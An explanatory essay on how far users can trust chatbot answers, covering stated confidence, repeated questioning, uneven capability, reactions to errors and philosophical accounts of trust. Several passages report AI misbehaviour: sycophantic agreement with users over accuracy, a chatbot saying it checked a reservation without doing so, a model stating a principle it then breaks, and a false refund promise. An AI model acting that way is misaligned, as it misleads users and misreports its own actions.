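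Confidence stated along with the answer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek scored 0.956 for discrimination and Sonnet 0.937, where 0.5 is chance, but these scores are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight mistakes. The researchers also had to correct several answers that the automatic marking had wrongly counted as errors, which makes a model look overconfident when it is right. In one case, the model correctly said that the tennis player Jimmy Connors had won eight Grand Slam titles, but the reference answer gave ten.

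The stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked DeepSeek in a separate request whether its answer was true, its average confidence was 77.6%, although 90.9% of its answers were right. They then reworded the request, in one version asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. This changed the stated confidence in the same answers by an average of 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the model and wording. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold, so if an operator showed users only answers above it, the wording would affect which answers they saw.

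Small changes matter even more when a mistake would be expensive. The traveller with the £400 ticket should call the airline if the chance of an error is more than one in 64, or about 1.6%. A stated confidence of 99% implies a 1% chance of error, which is below that threshold, but a different wording might have produced 95%, which implies 5% and is well above it. Low confidence is a better reason to check an answer than high confidence is to skip the check.

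The same problem arises for each claim in a longer answer. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims and give its confidence in each. Average confidence was 91.9% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83.0% for the five that it contradicted. One of those five had a confidence of at least 90%.

### Asking the same question again

Users can also repeat a question and see whether the answers agree. This works best in a new conversation, since otherwise the model receives its first answer along with the question and may repeat it. If two answers can't both be true, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because every answer comes from the same parameters and often the same documents. Sampling varies the words in the answers, but it doesn't remove a mistake the model has learned.

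If a model gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, three further attempts will all repeat it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In the earlier example, where the model gave a 90-day deadline 60% of the time, all three would give 90 days only about 22% of the time. Asking again can therefore show that a model's answers vary, but it often misses errors that the model makes consistently.

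Meyer and colleagues asked each of their questions three more times. All three repeats agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Even if the repeats had also agreed with all 90 of DeepSeek's right answers, 4 of the 94 answers with full agreement would have been wrong, or about 4%, compared with 9% of all its answers. Agreement would have roughly halved the error rate at best. Overall, it was also worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. (Operators also use repeated runs in formal tests, to measure how much a model's results vary.)

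### Asking "Are you sure?"

When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may do something like a person rechecking their answer, especially if it can search or write a new reasoning trace. But it may also treat the question as a sign that the user is dissatisfied. Post-training rewards replies that people like, and people often like agreement. The tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy is called *sycophancy*. Palod and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them more sycophantic and less reliable.

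When a user challenges a model's answer and the model stands by it, that is evidence the answer is right only if the model withdraws a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose 80 of its 100 answers are right. If it withdraws half of each kind when challenged, an answer it stands by still has an 80% chance of being right, and the challenge has tested only how readily the model defers. The chance also stays at 80% if the model never withdraws an answer. If it withdraws 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones, the chance rises to 94%. A user who sees a single reply can't tell which kind of model they are using.

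Kim and colleagues note that many studies have found that models change their answers when users challenge them, rephrase the question or ask it again. In June 2024, they had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again using suggested follow-up requests such as "Explain how confident you are in the answer" and "I think you are wrong. Try again". In 44 of 47 cases, participants gave the same final answer both times. In the other three, they replaced a wrong answer with a right one, but in two of these ChatGPT had given the right answer at the start of the second attempt or during it. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so the follow-up requests often reassured people without changing their answers.

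Asking a model for specific support is more useful than asking whether it is sure. Moffatt could have asked the airline's chatbot to quote the sentence that allowed applications after travel, then looked for that sentence on the linked page. The chatbot might have invented a quotation, but he could have checked it, whereas "yes, I'm sure" would have given him nothing to look up. Neutral wording also helps, because a sycophantic model may adopt the answer suggested by a question like "Isn't it 30 days?"

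### Asking what the model is and what it can do

People also ask a chatbot which version it is, whether it can search the web, or what it is bad at. A model can't read its version number from its parameters. It may have learned its name in post-training, or the system prompt may state it. If neither is the case, it has to rely on training text, which was mostly written before its release and covers older models more. It may then give the name of an earlier version or of another company's product. An operator can also switch to a new model and forget to update the name in the system prompt, and the chatbot will give the old one.

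A model's tools depend partly on the service, so the same model may be able to search the web in one product but not in another. Its description of its tools is good evidence if the software has given it an accurate and current list. Otherwise it may offer to make a booking it can't make, or deny being able to open a file that it can open. A sentence such as "I've checked your reservation" can also appear when the software hasn't looked anything up. A record of the search, or a detail that only the real reservation contains, is better evidence of a lookup.

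When a model describes its limits and habits, it may also state a rule that it doesn't follow. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. They collected only one answer to each version, so random variation could explain the change, but anyone relying on the stated principle would still have predicted the second choice wrongly. If a model says it never guesses at refund rules, its next answer about refunds could still be a guess.

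## Learning from experience where a model succeeds

Someone who uses a chatbot every week can judge it by its earlier answers as well as its latest one. They may remember that it repaired a spreadsheet formula but got a train time wrong, and use this to decide which tasks to give it next. To do this, they have to guess whether success at one task predicts success at another, and people tend to base that guess on what they know about other people.

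### Why the guess works with people

A person who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always add up a bill. Because people's abilities are correlated in this way, an observer can infer a lot about what else someone can do from a few observations. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this way of reasoning the "Ability Model" in *Human Learning about AI*. In this model, each person has a single level of ability in a subject, each task has a single level of difficulty, and success is more likely when ability is higher or difficulty is lower.

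Suppose half the applicants for a bookkeeping job are strong and half are weak. Strong applicants get 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard tasks right, while weak applicants get 70% and 10% right. An employer watches one applicant do one task. On an easy task, 5% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones fail, so an applicant who fails has a 5 in 35 chance of being strong, or about 14%. The same calculation gives the chance that an applicant is strong after each of the other possible results.

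| What the employer sees | Chance that the applicant is strong |
|---|---|
| Success on a hard task | 86% |
| Success on an easy task | 58% |
| Failure on a hard task | 31% |
| Failure on an easy task | 14% |

The employer learns most from a success on a hard task or a failure on an easy one.

Language models can break this pattern. *Uneven capability* means that a model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others that look similar or easier to a person. Researchers often call the boundary between the two a "jagged frontier". Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of earlier versions of ChatGPT, which passed a business-school course but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". An employer who saw an applicant make that mistake would not expect the same applicant to pass the course.

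### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, introduced the term *human generalization function* for the way people predict a model's other answers from the ones they have seen. To measure it, they asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests for language models.

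For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to change it, and used its predictions to choose more of those pairs. The final version of BERT scored 0.81 at predicting these changes, where guessing would score 0.5, so people's generalisations follow a pattern.

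Errors influenced people's estimates more than successes did. BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one, which matched a pattern in the survey. For example, it predicted that people would probably revise their estimate of how well a model knows chemistry after seeing it get a basic question about colour wrong, but would learn little from a correct answer.

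Such reasoning can lead people to use a better model badly. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn before it. A user might correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user asks each model 100 questions of every kind they trust it to answer, the first gets 100 out of 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300.

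The second user has a higher error rate but twice as many right answers. If a right answer is worth £1 and a wrong one costs £*w*, the first user gains £100 and the second gains £200 − £100*w*. The better model leaves its user worse off only if a wrong answer costs more than a right one is worth, as it easily could in medicine or law.

To see whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have about them. The score for each question was

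*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the predicted belief that the model will be right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who weights wrong answers this way should use the model only when *b* is at least *α* ÷ (1 + *α*), a threshold of 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average.

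At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model, had the worst (0.466). At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score (0.392) and GPT-4 had the worst (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal is real but small, and GPT-4's users could still accept fewer wrong answers in total. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people would feel about the questions a model gets wrong, and dividing by the highest possible average largely removes the effect of how many questions it gets wrong. Suppose one model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and people accept 62% of those errors, while another gets 60 wrong and people accept 61%. People then accept about 12 wrong answers from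 the first model and 37 from the second, even though the first has the lower score. The result is evidence that GPT-4's errors were slightly harder to foresee, but it rests on predicted beliefs after a single answer, and nobody in the study used a model.

### Mistaking human difficulty for the model's difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux tested a more specific idea, that people expect a model to find a task hard if people find it hard. They call this *human projection* and express it as a weighted average:

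perceived difficulty = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × difficulty for the model

A person judges the model by its own pattern of success if *λ* is 0, and exactly as they would judge a human if *λ* is 1.

The researchers took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82% right. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a question did not predict whether ChatGPT would fail it. Newer models do much better at school mathematics, but the researchers needed a model whose errors did not depend on how hard people found the questions.

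The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it an 80% chance of success on average, very close to its actual success rate. They gave it about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, but the cues they used to distinguish between questions were unrelated to where ChatGPT went wrong.

People also learned from the model's answers as the employer would. Their expectations rose more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one. Going from the easiest to the hardest questions in the experiment changed the effect of a success by about 13 percentage points, but the effect of a failure by only about 5.

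If people reason this way, they may use a model for every task or for none. Those who see it beat people at hard tasks conclude that it has more ability and so must be better at easy tasks too, and those who see it do worse than people at easy tasks expect it to be worse at hard ones as well. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, with full projection, using the model for only one of the two kinds of task is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. Never using it is always stable, because a person who never uses it sees nothing that could change their mind.

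Researchers tested over-adoption with two sets of problems. People succeeded 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI system succeeded 66% of the time on both. Participants assigned 60 practice problems, one at a time, to either a random person or the AI system, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten final problems from each set.

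| Who solves the final problems | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI all of them | 13.2 |
| People all of them | 10.1 |
| AI the easy ones, people the hard ones | 8.9 |

Some participants saw the AI system presented as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, while others saw it described as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI system everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. The humanlike presentation probably encouraged people to treat the system's abilities as human.

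These groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier, larger sample, people also gave the AI system everything less often when it was a black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of them misjudged which set was harder, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

Projection also can't explain every case of over-adoption. If a participant gave 15 of the easy practice problems to people and 15 to the AI system, the AI system would do at least as well about three times in ten by luck. Such luck could have misled participants in either group, so it doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but it may explain some of the 34%.

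In this experiment, over-adoption was also a much smaller mistake than under-adoption. Giving the AI system everything meant 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20, while giving it nothing meant 4.3 fewer.

### Distrust after a visible error

Psychologists studied under-adoption before language models became common. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people abandon simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes and judge them more harshly than they judge human advisers. This is called *algorithm aversion*. Other studies have found people favouring algorithms over human judgement, so aversion is not a general rule.

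An error is sometimes a good reason to stop using a tool, but a single one may be weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a human adviser 80% of the time. The chatbot has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers, so a user who gives up on it after the first mistake will probably return within ten answers to an adviser who is wrong twice as often.

The kind of error matters too. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have already checked, so its typical failure is a good answer to a different question. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat and advice on the best brand of baby food are equally useless, but the second is a much stranger mistake because a person might have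 misunderstood the question in the first way.

The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey, three useful and two useless. In the useless exchanges, one group saw reasonable misunderstandings and the other saw strange ones, which separate raters had judged equally useless. The strange errors reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones. When then offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 49% of those who saw reasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey.

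Parents who gave up on Dewey because of a strange error may have lost a useful service, since users rated most of its answers as very useful. Strange errors were also arguably less dangerous than wrong answers that stayed on the subject. A parent who asked about car seats and got advice about baby food would notice the mistake, but might not notice a wrong answer about car seats. The experiment did not test whether a chatbot that makes strange errors goes on to make more errors, so it can't show how much of the lost trust was unjustified.

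Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern with a different task. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed. The failures were all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

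| Error rate seen | Mean bid | Bid that would match the tool's record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the expected reward, which is the reward multiplied by the tool's success rate. People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only $0.06 while the expected reward fell by $0.20. They also bid far less than the expected reward when the tool had failed only once. These low bids look like underreliance, but participants had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted their skill, disliked the effort or wanted to avoid losing money. No group bid for a human helper, so the low bids aren't evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

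Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Mean bids were $0.23 and $0.25, respectively, and the margin of error includes an effect as large as that of two additional errors. The kind of error therefore probably had at most a modest effect on average bids, but the experiment doesn't rule one out.

### How far the findings agree

The results may differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to predict particular answers, while Anthis and colleagues mainly compared bids. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams lowered expectations more than errors on harder ones. People may therefore project human difficulty onto AI when they state a belief, even if the effect is too weak to show in a bid of a few cents.

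An average bid can also fail to show what people learned, because participants bid on both simple and complex diagrams. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

The pattern was also easy to notice, because the errors all fell at one end of the range and participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity. Anthis and colleagues suggest separating *alignment*, meaning whether a tool fails where people expect it to, from *clarity*, meaning how sure people are about where it fails. A calculator can't hold a conversation, but this causes no trouble because everybody knows it. Participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, perhaps because they had heard less about AI's odd failures. This difference came from an exploratory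 analysis, so it needs a separate test.

These explanations are incomplete. In the parenting experiment, strange errors changed what people did as well as what they said. In the experiment with Morgan, a third of participants still gave the AI system everything after 60 practice problems with coloured labels for the easy and hard sets, so a clear pattern and plenty of practice are not always enough. People may also draw different conclusions from a strange misunderstanding than from a failure on a simple diagram. Anthis and colleagues propose testing their explanation directly by varying the difficulty of the tasks and how easily people can learn the pattern of errors.

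### The average error and the errors a user meets

Even a person who did not project human difficulty could misjudge an uneven model by relying on its average performance. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why with a bridge made of alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, in which the long spans sag dangerously. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

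0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If spans are safe on average up to 6 metres, the engineer approves the bridge, but the walker should stay off it. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

In the formal version, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answer at certain points, which correspond to the bridge's supports, and estimates the answers in between. Gans assumes that right answers vary along the line as a random walk does, so that the difference between two answers has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error, or error variance, is

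*d*(*X* − *d*) ÷ *X*

The error variance is zero at either end of the gap and reaches *X*/4 in the middle. The average of *d*(*X* − *d*) over the gap is *X*²/6, so the mean error variance is *X*/6. A task in an 8-metre gap therefore has four times the expected error variance of a task in a 2-metre gap, and the user's task is four times as likely to fall in the 8-metre gap.

For any mix of gaps, the average gap that a user meets is the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. On the bridge, CV is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, so the average gap the user meets is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the model's known points instead fall at random, with an average of *λ* per metre, the gaps have a mean of 1/*λ* and an equal standard deviation, so the multiplier is 2. The user then meets gaps averaging 2/*λ*, and the mean error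 variance is 2/*λ* ÷ 6 = 1/(3*λ*).

Whether the model is worth using depends on how much error the user can tolerate. Gans sets the gain from using it on a task at 1 − (error variance ÷ *q*), compared with zero for not using it. The tolerance *q* is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to spot. A user who can't tell good tasks from bad ones should adopt the model only if

*q* ≥ 1/(3*λ*)

Someone who relied on the average gap would set the threshold at 1/(6*λ*), half the correct value. Anyone whose tolerance fell between the two thresholds would adopt the model and be worse off. Gans expects this to happen in organisations where managers choose a system on its average test score and employees then find it worse than promised.

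### Why a better model can be just as uneven

Gans treats a larger or better-trained model as one with more known points. With twice as many points, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres. The table compares the two bridges for a user with a tolerance of 1.

| | Spans of 2 and 8 m | Spans of 1 and 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Average span | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| Average span for the walker | 6.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Walker's average ÷ ordinary average | 1.36 | 1.36 |
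| Mean error variance for the user | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Gain per task, using the model for everything | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Gain per task, using it only where it is good enough | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Every gap has halved and so has the mean error variance, but the errors are no more even than before, and the user still spends 80% of the time in the longer gaps. If the user gives the model tasks where mistakes do twice as much harm, the tolerance falls to 0.5 and the gain from using it for everything is −0.13 again. Users who move to higher-stakes tasks as fast as the model improves therefore see no benefit from the improvement.

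The last row shows how much a user gains from knowing where the model works. With the original spans, such a user can rely on it throughout the 2-metre gaps and within about 1.2 metres of either end of the 8-metre gaps, which together make up 43% of tasks. They gain 0.24 per task, whereas they would lose 0.13 per task if they used the model for everything. With the shorter spans, the model is good enough everywhere for this user, so knowing where it works adds nothing.

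The unevenness persists because Gans assumes that new known points keep the same pattern of gaps. A developer could instead concentrate on the widest gaps. On 10 metres of the original bridge, a support in the middle of the 8-metre span would reduce the user's mean error variance by 0.53, from 1.13 to 0.60. A support in the middle of the 2-metre span would reduce it by only 0.03. A test that counted every gap equally would show the same improvement in both cases, so the developer could not use it to tell which support was more useful.

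Gans presents no data from real models. The argument shows how surprising failures could persist while average scores improve, but measuring how uneven a particular model is requires testing it.

### Why the map is slow to learn

Users are seldom told which tasks a model does well, so they have to find out by checking its answers. They learn from each check about one task and, to some extent, about tasks they consider similar. Checks can also be misleading, because a model may succeed by luck on a kind of task it usually fails.

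Gans calculates how quickly a user's uncertainty would shrink if they always checked the kind of task they were least sure about. After *t* checks, the largest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to *γ* ÷ *t*, where *γ* measures how much there is to learn from *t* checks. *γ* grows faster when tasks can differ in more ways, such as subject, length, wording and file format. In one version for a rough, irregular map, halving this limit takes 4 times as many checks if tasks differ in one way, 64 times as many if they differ in five, and 2,048 times as many if they differ in ten, ignoring small terms.

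Gans calls this "a speed limit on mastery", but strictly it sets a maximum on how much uncertainty can remain, so learning could be faster. The limit helps explain why someone who uses a model for one standard form might learn where it fails sooner than someone who asks it about everything.

Careful users may also stop learning too early. A lawyer who has seen a model invent court decisions may never ask it for one again, and so never find out whether a later version has improved. Gans calls this the "abstention trap". It resembles Dreyfuss and Raux's result that people who never use a system never see a reason to start. Gans's argument assumes that updates never make a model worse at anything, but real updates sometimes do.

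Users can still learn where else a model succeeds by starting from the tasks they already give it. If it does unexpectedly well on a task they only just trust it with, they have reason to try similar ones. They could also discover improvements by occasionally giving it a task they normally wouldn't, as long as they check the answer before acting on it.

### Averages over a user's own tasks

Whether an average matches a user's experience depends on how it is calculated. The engineer counted each span once, but an average over every metre of the bridge would have given 6.8, which is what the walker experiences. Likewise, a model's average error matches a user's experience if each kind of task is weighted by how often that user does it.

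Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of baggage questions and 60% of refund questions correctly. It would score 77.5% on a test that weights the two subjects equally. At an airline where 80% of customers' questions are about refunds and the rest are about baggage, it would be right 67% of the time. If those proportions were reversed, it would be right 88% of the time. An airline could calculate its own figure from the two separate scores and its records of what customers ask, or measure it directly on a sample of their questions.

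The second airline's experience is better than the equal-weight average. This can't happen in Gans's basic model, where tasks arise evenly along the line and so fall more often in long gaps. If developers put most effort into the questions people ask most, common tasks will lie in short gaps and many users will do better than the equal-weight average. People with unusual questions will do worse, and they are also less likely to find someone who has already discovered where the language model fails.

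## Why long use does not make a model well known

Using a chatbot every day for two years gives someone only some of the kinds of knowledge they would have of a travel agent they had used for years, though they may feel they know both equally well. A regular customer knows which of the agent's bookings went well. They also know that she is careful, would hate to lose them as a customer, and earns commission on insurance, so her advice on insurance needs a second opinion. They can hear when she is guessing, and their neighbours can tell them how she treats other customers.

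A careful person tends to stay careful, but can get tired or take offence. A model is steadier in one respect, because its parameters stay fixed during ordinary use, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains. But its answers also depend on the instructions, documents and conversation it receives, which change all the time.

The agent could lose a customer through one bad booking. A model has no reputation of its own to protect, although the companies behind it do. A company whose model answers a million questions a month has reason to keep the overall error rate tolerable, but that protects each customer much less than the agent's risk of losing their business.

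Considering a company's motives can even mislead people. They tend to believe a company when it admits something that will cost it money. The Air Canada chatbot's false promise of a late refund looked like such an admission, so a customer who thought about the airline's interests might have found it especially credible.

A model's stated confidence is some evidence of whether it is right, but its ordinary prose sounds much the same whether it is right or wrong. Other people's reports help only if they describe the same system, and two people who seem to be using the same chatbot may be using systems that behave quite differently.

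### Magnus on familiar sources

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2025) asks whether he could believe a chatbot even as much as he believes a shop's website that lists an item as out of stock. When a student tells him that they come from Vermont, he assumes that they know this and are sincere. He argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can't be knowledgeable or sincere in that way. Reading its answer is more like reading a stranger's claim online. Magnus examines five of the ways people judge such claims.

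One way to judge whether to trust a source is to ask whether it is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it has learned how people write about the world and has no separate model of the world. A language model trained on chess games and chess gossip might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. One objection he considers is that a model trained only on records of Othello games formed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot is also trained on text about the game's history and Shakespeare's *Othello*, all of which can influence its next move.

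This is the weakest step in the argument. It gives a reason to expect failures in some contexts, but only testing can show how common they are. Magnus also says that a program that must cite real sources should look them up in a database, and many services now do. Lin cites PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads whole scientific papers before answering. On questions about the scientific literature, 85.2% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

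Expert style is another familiar sign, but a model can write like a physicist without having learned the physics.

Readers can also reject an answer because its content is implausible. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can tell from the name that this is wrong. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot may present a guess in the same way as a fact, without the warning a sincere person would give.

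A fourth method is to test the source on something the reader already knows. (Magnus calls this calibration, a different sense from the one used so far.) This works with an ordinary source because its knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about the thesis, it correctly replied that it had no information. When he asked first about a related and much-discussed argument, it often answered well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. The good answer would have encouraged a reader to believe what followed about the thesis.

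The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. He wonders why a reader who also consults traditional sources needs the chatbot at all.

An experiment with models from 2023 supports him on the fourth method more than on the fifth. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, wording each request in 32 slightly different ways. Across the models, answers were more consistent for people whose pages had more views, with a correlation of 0.72. Someone who tested a model on famous people would therefore have learned little about how it handled obscure ones. The gaps in a model's knowledge may overlap with the reader's because people tend to write and read less about obscure subjects.

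GPT-4 was more often right when its answers agreed. It gave the right date 54.4% of the time overall, but 90.8% of the time when it gave the same date for a person under all 32 wordings of the question. Few users would ask 32 times, and nearly one in ten of these unanimous answers was still wrong.

Magnus concludes that people should trust a chatbot only if they have a reason they can explain clearly, and that the familiar methods don't supply one. He doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can't be trusted.

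### Easy to use and hard to see into

Long practice with a chatbot may even make people less watchful. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues distinguish several senses in which a tool can be transparent. A hammer is transparent to an experienced carpenter, who thinks about the nail and hardly notices the hammer. With some practice, a chatbot becomes transparent in the same way, and its plain sentences are easy to understand. But users can't see what data the developer trained it on or why it gave a particular answer.

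Heersmink and colleagues argue that people notice a computer mouse when its battery dies, but notice a chatbot's obviously wrong answer only if they know enough to recognize the error. ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo da Vinci painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815, which would alert only someone who knew roughly when he lived. Other users would carry on, and each smooth exchange might add to their sense of knowing the system. The researchers didn't test this argument on users.

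A user deciding whether to trust a model can be compared to a layperson who has to choose between two disagreeing experts. The layperson can't follow the science but can look at each expert's track record, interests and standing among other experts. These clues are harder to use with a model. Its good exam results may reflect subjects that its training data covered well, and users can't see which subjects those were. Its biases are hard to predict for the same reason. For most instruments, some expert understands them well enough to vouch for their readings, but no expert can vouch for a chatbot's answers in general.

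### Whether a tested record is enough

People constantly depend on things they can't inspect. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody can master every subject, so everyone relies on other people's expertise. On their view of knowledge, a system needs to track the truth reliably but doesn't need to understand it. A nurse can use a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works, and doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Second-hand knowledge is often better than anything a person could find out alone. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) note in *Foundation models for research* that this is true even of scientists in their own field.

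This is a strong reply to Magnus. Suppose an airline has checked 10,000 of its chatbot's answers about baggage and found 9,990 right. A customer with a baggage question then has an excellent reason to believe the chatbot, and can explain that reason clearly without deciding whether a chatbot has beliefs, just as people can rely on the shop's website, which has none. Requiring people to see inside a source before trusting it would also rule out human experts, since human thinking can be opaque too, as Heersmink and colleagues accept.

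Magnus objects that no single reliability figure makes sense for chatbots, because the figure depends on the chatbot, the date, the topic and the wording. This is a good reason to state those conditions with the figure, but the figure is still meaningful. The comparison with a thermometer is weakest on this point, because a thermometer measures one quantity and works the same way from day to day, so its record applies to the next reading. The airline's figure applies to the next answer only if the model, the service around it and the kind of question haven't changed, which customers usually can't tell.

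Marchal and colleagues at Google think competence isn't enough. They also want AI systems' claims to be open to refutation, and technical records that show where information came from.

### Trusting the model or the people behind it

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for any attitude to a machine. In Annette Baier's account, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, so they can betray that trust, whereas a tool can only disappoint. Katherine Hawley's account requires only a commitment. Passengers can trust a pilot who feels nothing for them personally, because the pilot has taken on the job of flying them safely. Bruynseels and colleagues, who compare the two accounts, conclude that people can rely on models but should reserve trust for the people and organisations behind them, partly to keep it clear who is responsible. The tribunal in Moffatt's case also held the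 airline responsible, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a short paper, treats one kind of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people can have towards objects as well as other people. To make this kind of trust safe, it asks users to stay vigilant, meaning that they are ready to question the system if they see signs of a malfunction. They don't actively look for such signs, because that would be incompatible with trust. This approach suits a language model less well than a machine that rattles before it breaks, because a model's wrong answers often look just like right ones, so a user who waits for a sign may never see one.

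The wider definition of trust used so far, the expectation that something will serve a person well, covers both machines and companies, but the two need different evidence. Trust in an airline depends on whether it keeps its commitments, for instance by paying when its chatbot misleads someone, while reliance on the chatbot should depend on how often it is right. An airline could promptly compensate every customer its chatbot misled and still have a chatbot that gets half its refund questions wrong.

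### What can change under the same name

Developers can update a model without telling its users. Heersmink and colleagues report that ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815 in early March 2023 but to 1502 that July, close to the usual date of about 1503. They suggest that it had learned from its mistakes. But they also report an answer of 1802 from that same March, so at least some of the variation may have been random. Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved generally, or the developer may have fixed only that answer. A user can't tell which, so they need to retest what they learned about the model before an update.

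Services built on the same model can also behave differently, because operators add their own instructions, tools and filters. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters are public. In the official app, filters interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Training also built some of the censorship into the model, but other groups have altered the parameters to produce versions that answer such questions. Two people may therefore give opposite but accurate reports of whether DeepSeek-R1 will discuss the protests.

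Memory gives users of the same product different experiences. Lin distinguishes three places where information can be stored: the model's parameters, the text of the current conversation, and records that the product keeps outside the model. When a chatbot seems to have got to know someone, this is usually because the software has saved notes about the person and adds them to later requests, not because the model's parameters have changed. A newcomer may therefore learn less from someone's experience the longer that person has used the service.

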